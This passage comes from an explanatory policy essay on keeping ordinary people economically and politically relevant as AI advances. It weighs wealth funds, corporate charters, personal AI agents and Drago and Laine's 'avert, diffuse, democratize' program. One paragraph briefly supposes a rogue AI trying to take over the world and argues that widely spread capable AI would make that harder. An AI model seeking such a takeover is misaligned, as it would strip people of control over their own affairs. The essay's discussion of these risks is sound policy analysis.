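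Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework that would spread the power more widely. It would require every AI company to have a public charter and to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She has not introduced it as a bill.

The best reply to the worry about dependence is to act early. People can still vote and strike, and governments still need their taxes, so they can demand shares or a constitutional guarantee. The oil precedents support this. Norway claimed its seabed before anyone found oil, and Alaskans amended their constitution a year before oil began to flow through the state's main pipeline. American voters also seem to care about AI now. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half said that AI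 and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate in November.

People can still lose a right they won early, as Alaskans found with their dividend. But taking away something people already have is usually harder than refusing to give it to them, as with welfare programs in oil states.

### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine want governments to prepare a public wealth fund and constitutional guarantees, but they also want to keep people useful to states and firms for as long as possible. They call their program "avert, diffuse, democratize".

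"Avert" means building defenses against AI catastrophes. If someone used AI to engineer a pandemic, for example, a frightened public might let one government or company take control of all advanced AI. Drago and Laine consider such centralized control the most likely way to trigger the curse. They want companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders, cities to test wastewater for new diseases, and programmers to use AI to rewrite insecure old software. Governments would fund this work much as the United States funded Covid vaccines through Operation Warp Speed.

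"Diffuse" means getting AI into ordinary people's hands. In the short term, companies would build tools that make workers more productive but leave them in charge, including cheap open models that a small business could adapt with its own knowledge. In the long term, everyone would have AI agents that answered to them personally. The agents would earn money by acting on their owner's judgment and local knowledge, and the state would tax the owner's income. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

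Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds personalized AI for individuals, so he has a commercial interest in this part of the program. The claim that personal AI would protect people therefore deserves a close look.

### How long could people stay useful?

The pay of a worker who uses AI depends on how much the worker adds to what the AI could produce alone. Suppose an AI produces $1,000 of work a day alone, and $1,100 with a person using it. An employer would pay that person up to $100 a day. If the AI improves and produces $2,000 a day alone, and human corrections only slow it down, the employer would pay the person nothing, even though the two together produce far more than before.

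This has already happened in chess. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

Drago and Laine accept that augmentation can't last forever, but they expect it to last at least a few years and think those years are valuable. People would have more time to acquire savings, skills and a share of the AI economy, and governments would have more time to reform. In April 2025 they estimated from the trend at the time that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person a month. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so augmentation may not last as long as they hoped. Work that is vague or depends on a lot of context could still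 take longer to automate.

Personal agents might not extend this period by much. When everyone has equally good AI, one person's agent can earn more than another's only if its owner contributes something extra, like private data, local knowledge or more computing power. An agent that works closely with its owner could also learn much of what the owner knows. In the long run, most people's income would then depend on how much computing power and other capital they owned.

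Individual ownership has an advantage over Sanders's fund, because no president could control everyone's shares through a commission. But individuals can sell what they own, whereas Alaskans can't sell a share of the Permanent Fund. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply to investors.

### Does spreading powerful AI make the world more dangerous?

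Drago and Laine acknowledge that giving more people access to powerful AI raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, which is why the first step in their plan is to avert AI catastrophes. Suppose one person in ten million would use AI to try to start a pandemic. If a thousand people had access to a capable enough model, almost certainly none of them would try. If a billion people had access, about a hundred would. An AI company can cut off a customer who seems dangerous, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

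Drago and Laine answer that good defenses would make most attacks fail. They add that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world in which many other people had capable AI, unless it could improve itself extremely fast. The argument about defenses is plausible for computer security, where defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses first. It is less reassuring for biology, since a new pathogen can spread faster than people can make vaccines or install air filters. Drago and Laine noted in 2025 that DNA screening was still voluntary. It therefore matters a great deal whether governments build the defenses before companies release dangerous models, and companies could release them long before governments finish.

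A compromise would be to share older models widely and keep the most capable ones under tighter control. Whether that would protect people's economic position depends on how much the extra capability is worth. A family restaurant probably doesn't need the best AI to plan its menus. But in finance or scientific research, where whoever finds something first often gets most of the reward, people with older models could lose almost every time.

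"Democratize" covers the institutions that would have to make these choices. Drago and Laine want stricter rules on campaign money and corruption. They also want courts and legislatures to work fast enough to check a government that uses AI. They suggest AI tools that help politicians understand what voters want and help voters see who has lobbied for a law.

These reforms don't require anyone to have a job, so they would matter most after augmentation had stopped working. But a program meant to make up for weak institutions would then rely on democratic institutions and property rights, when people are no longer economically useful. If premise 4 is true without exception, the program only delays the curse. For the program to succeed, some institutions must survive the loss of the revenue motive, and in that case a well-protected public fund might survive too.
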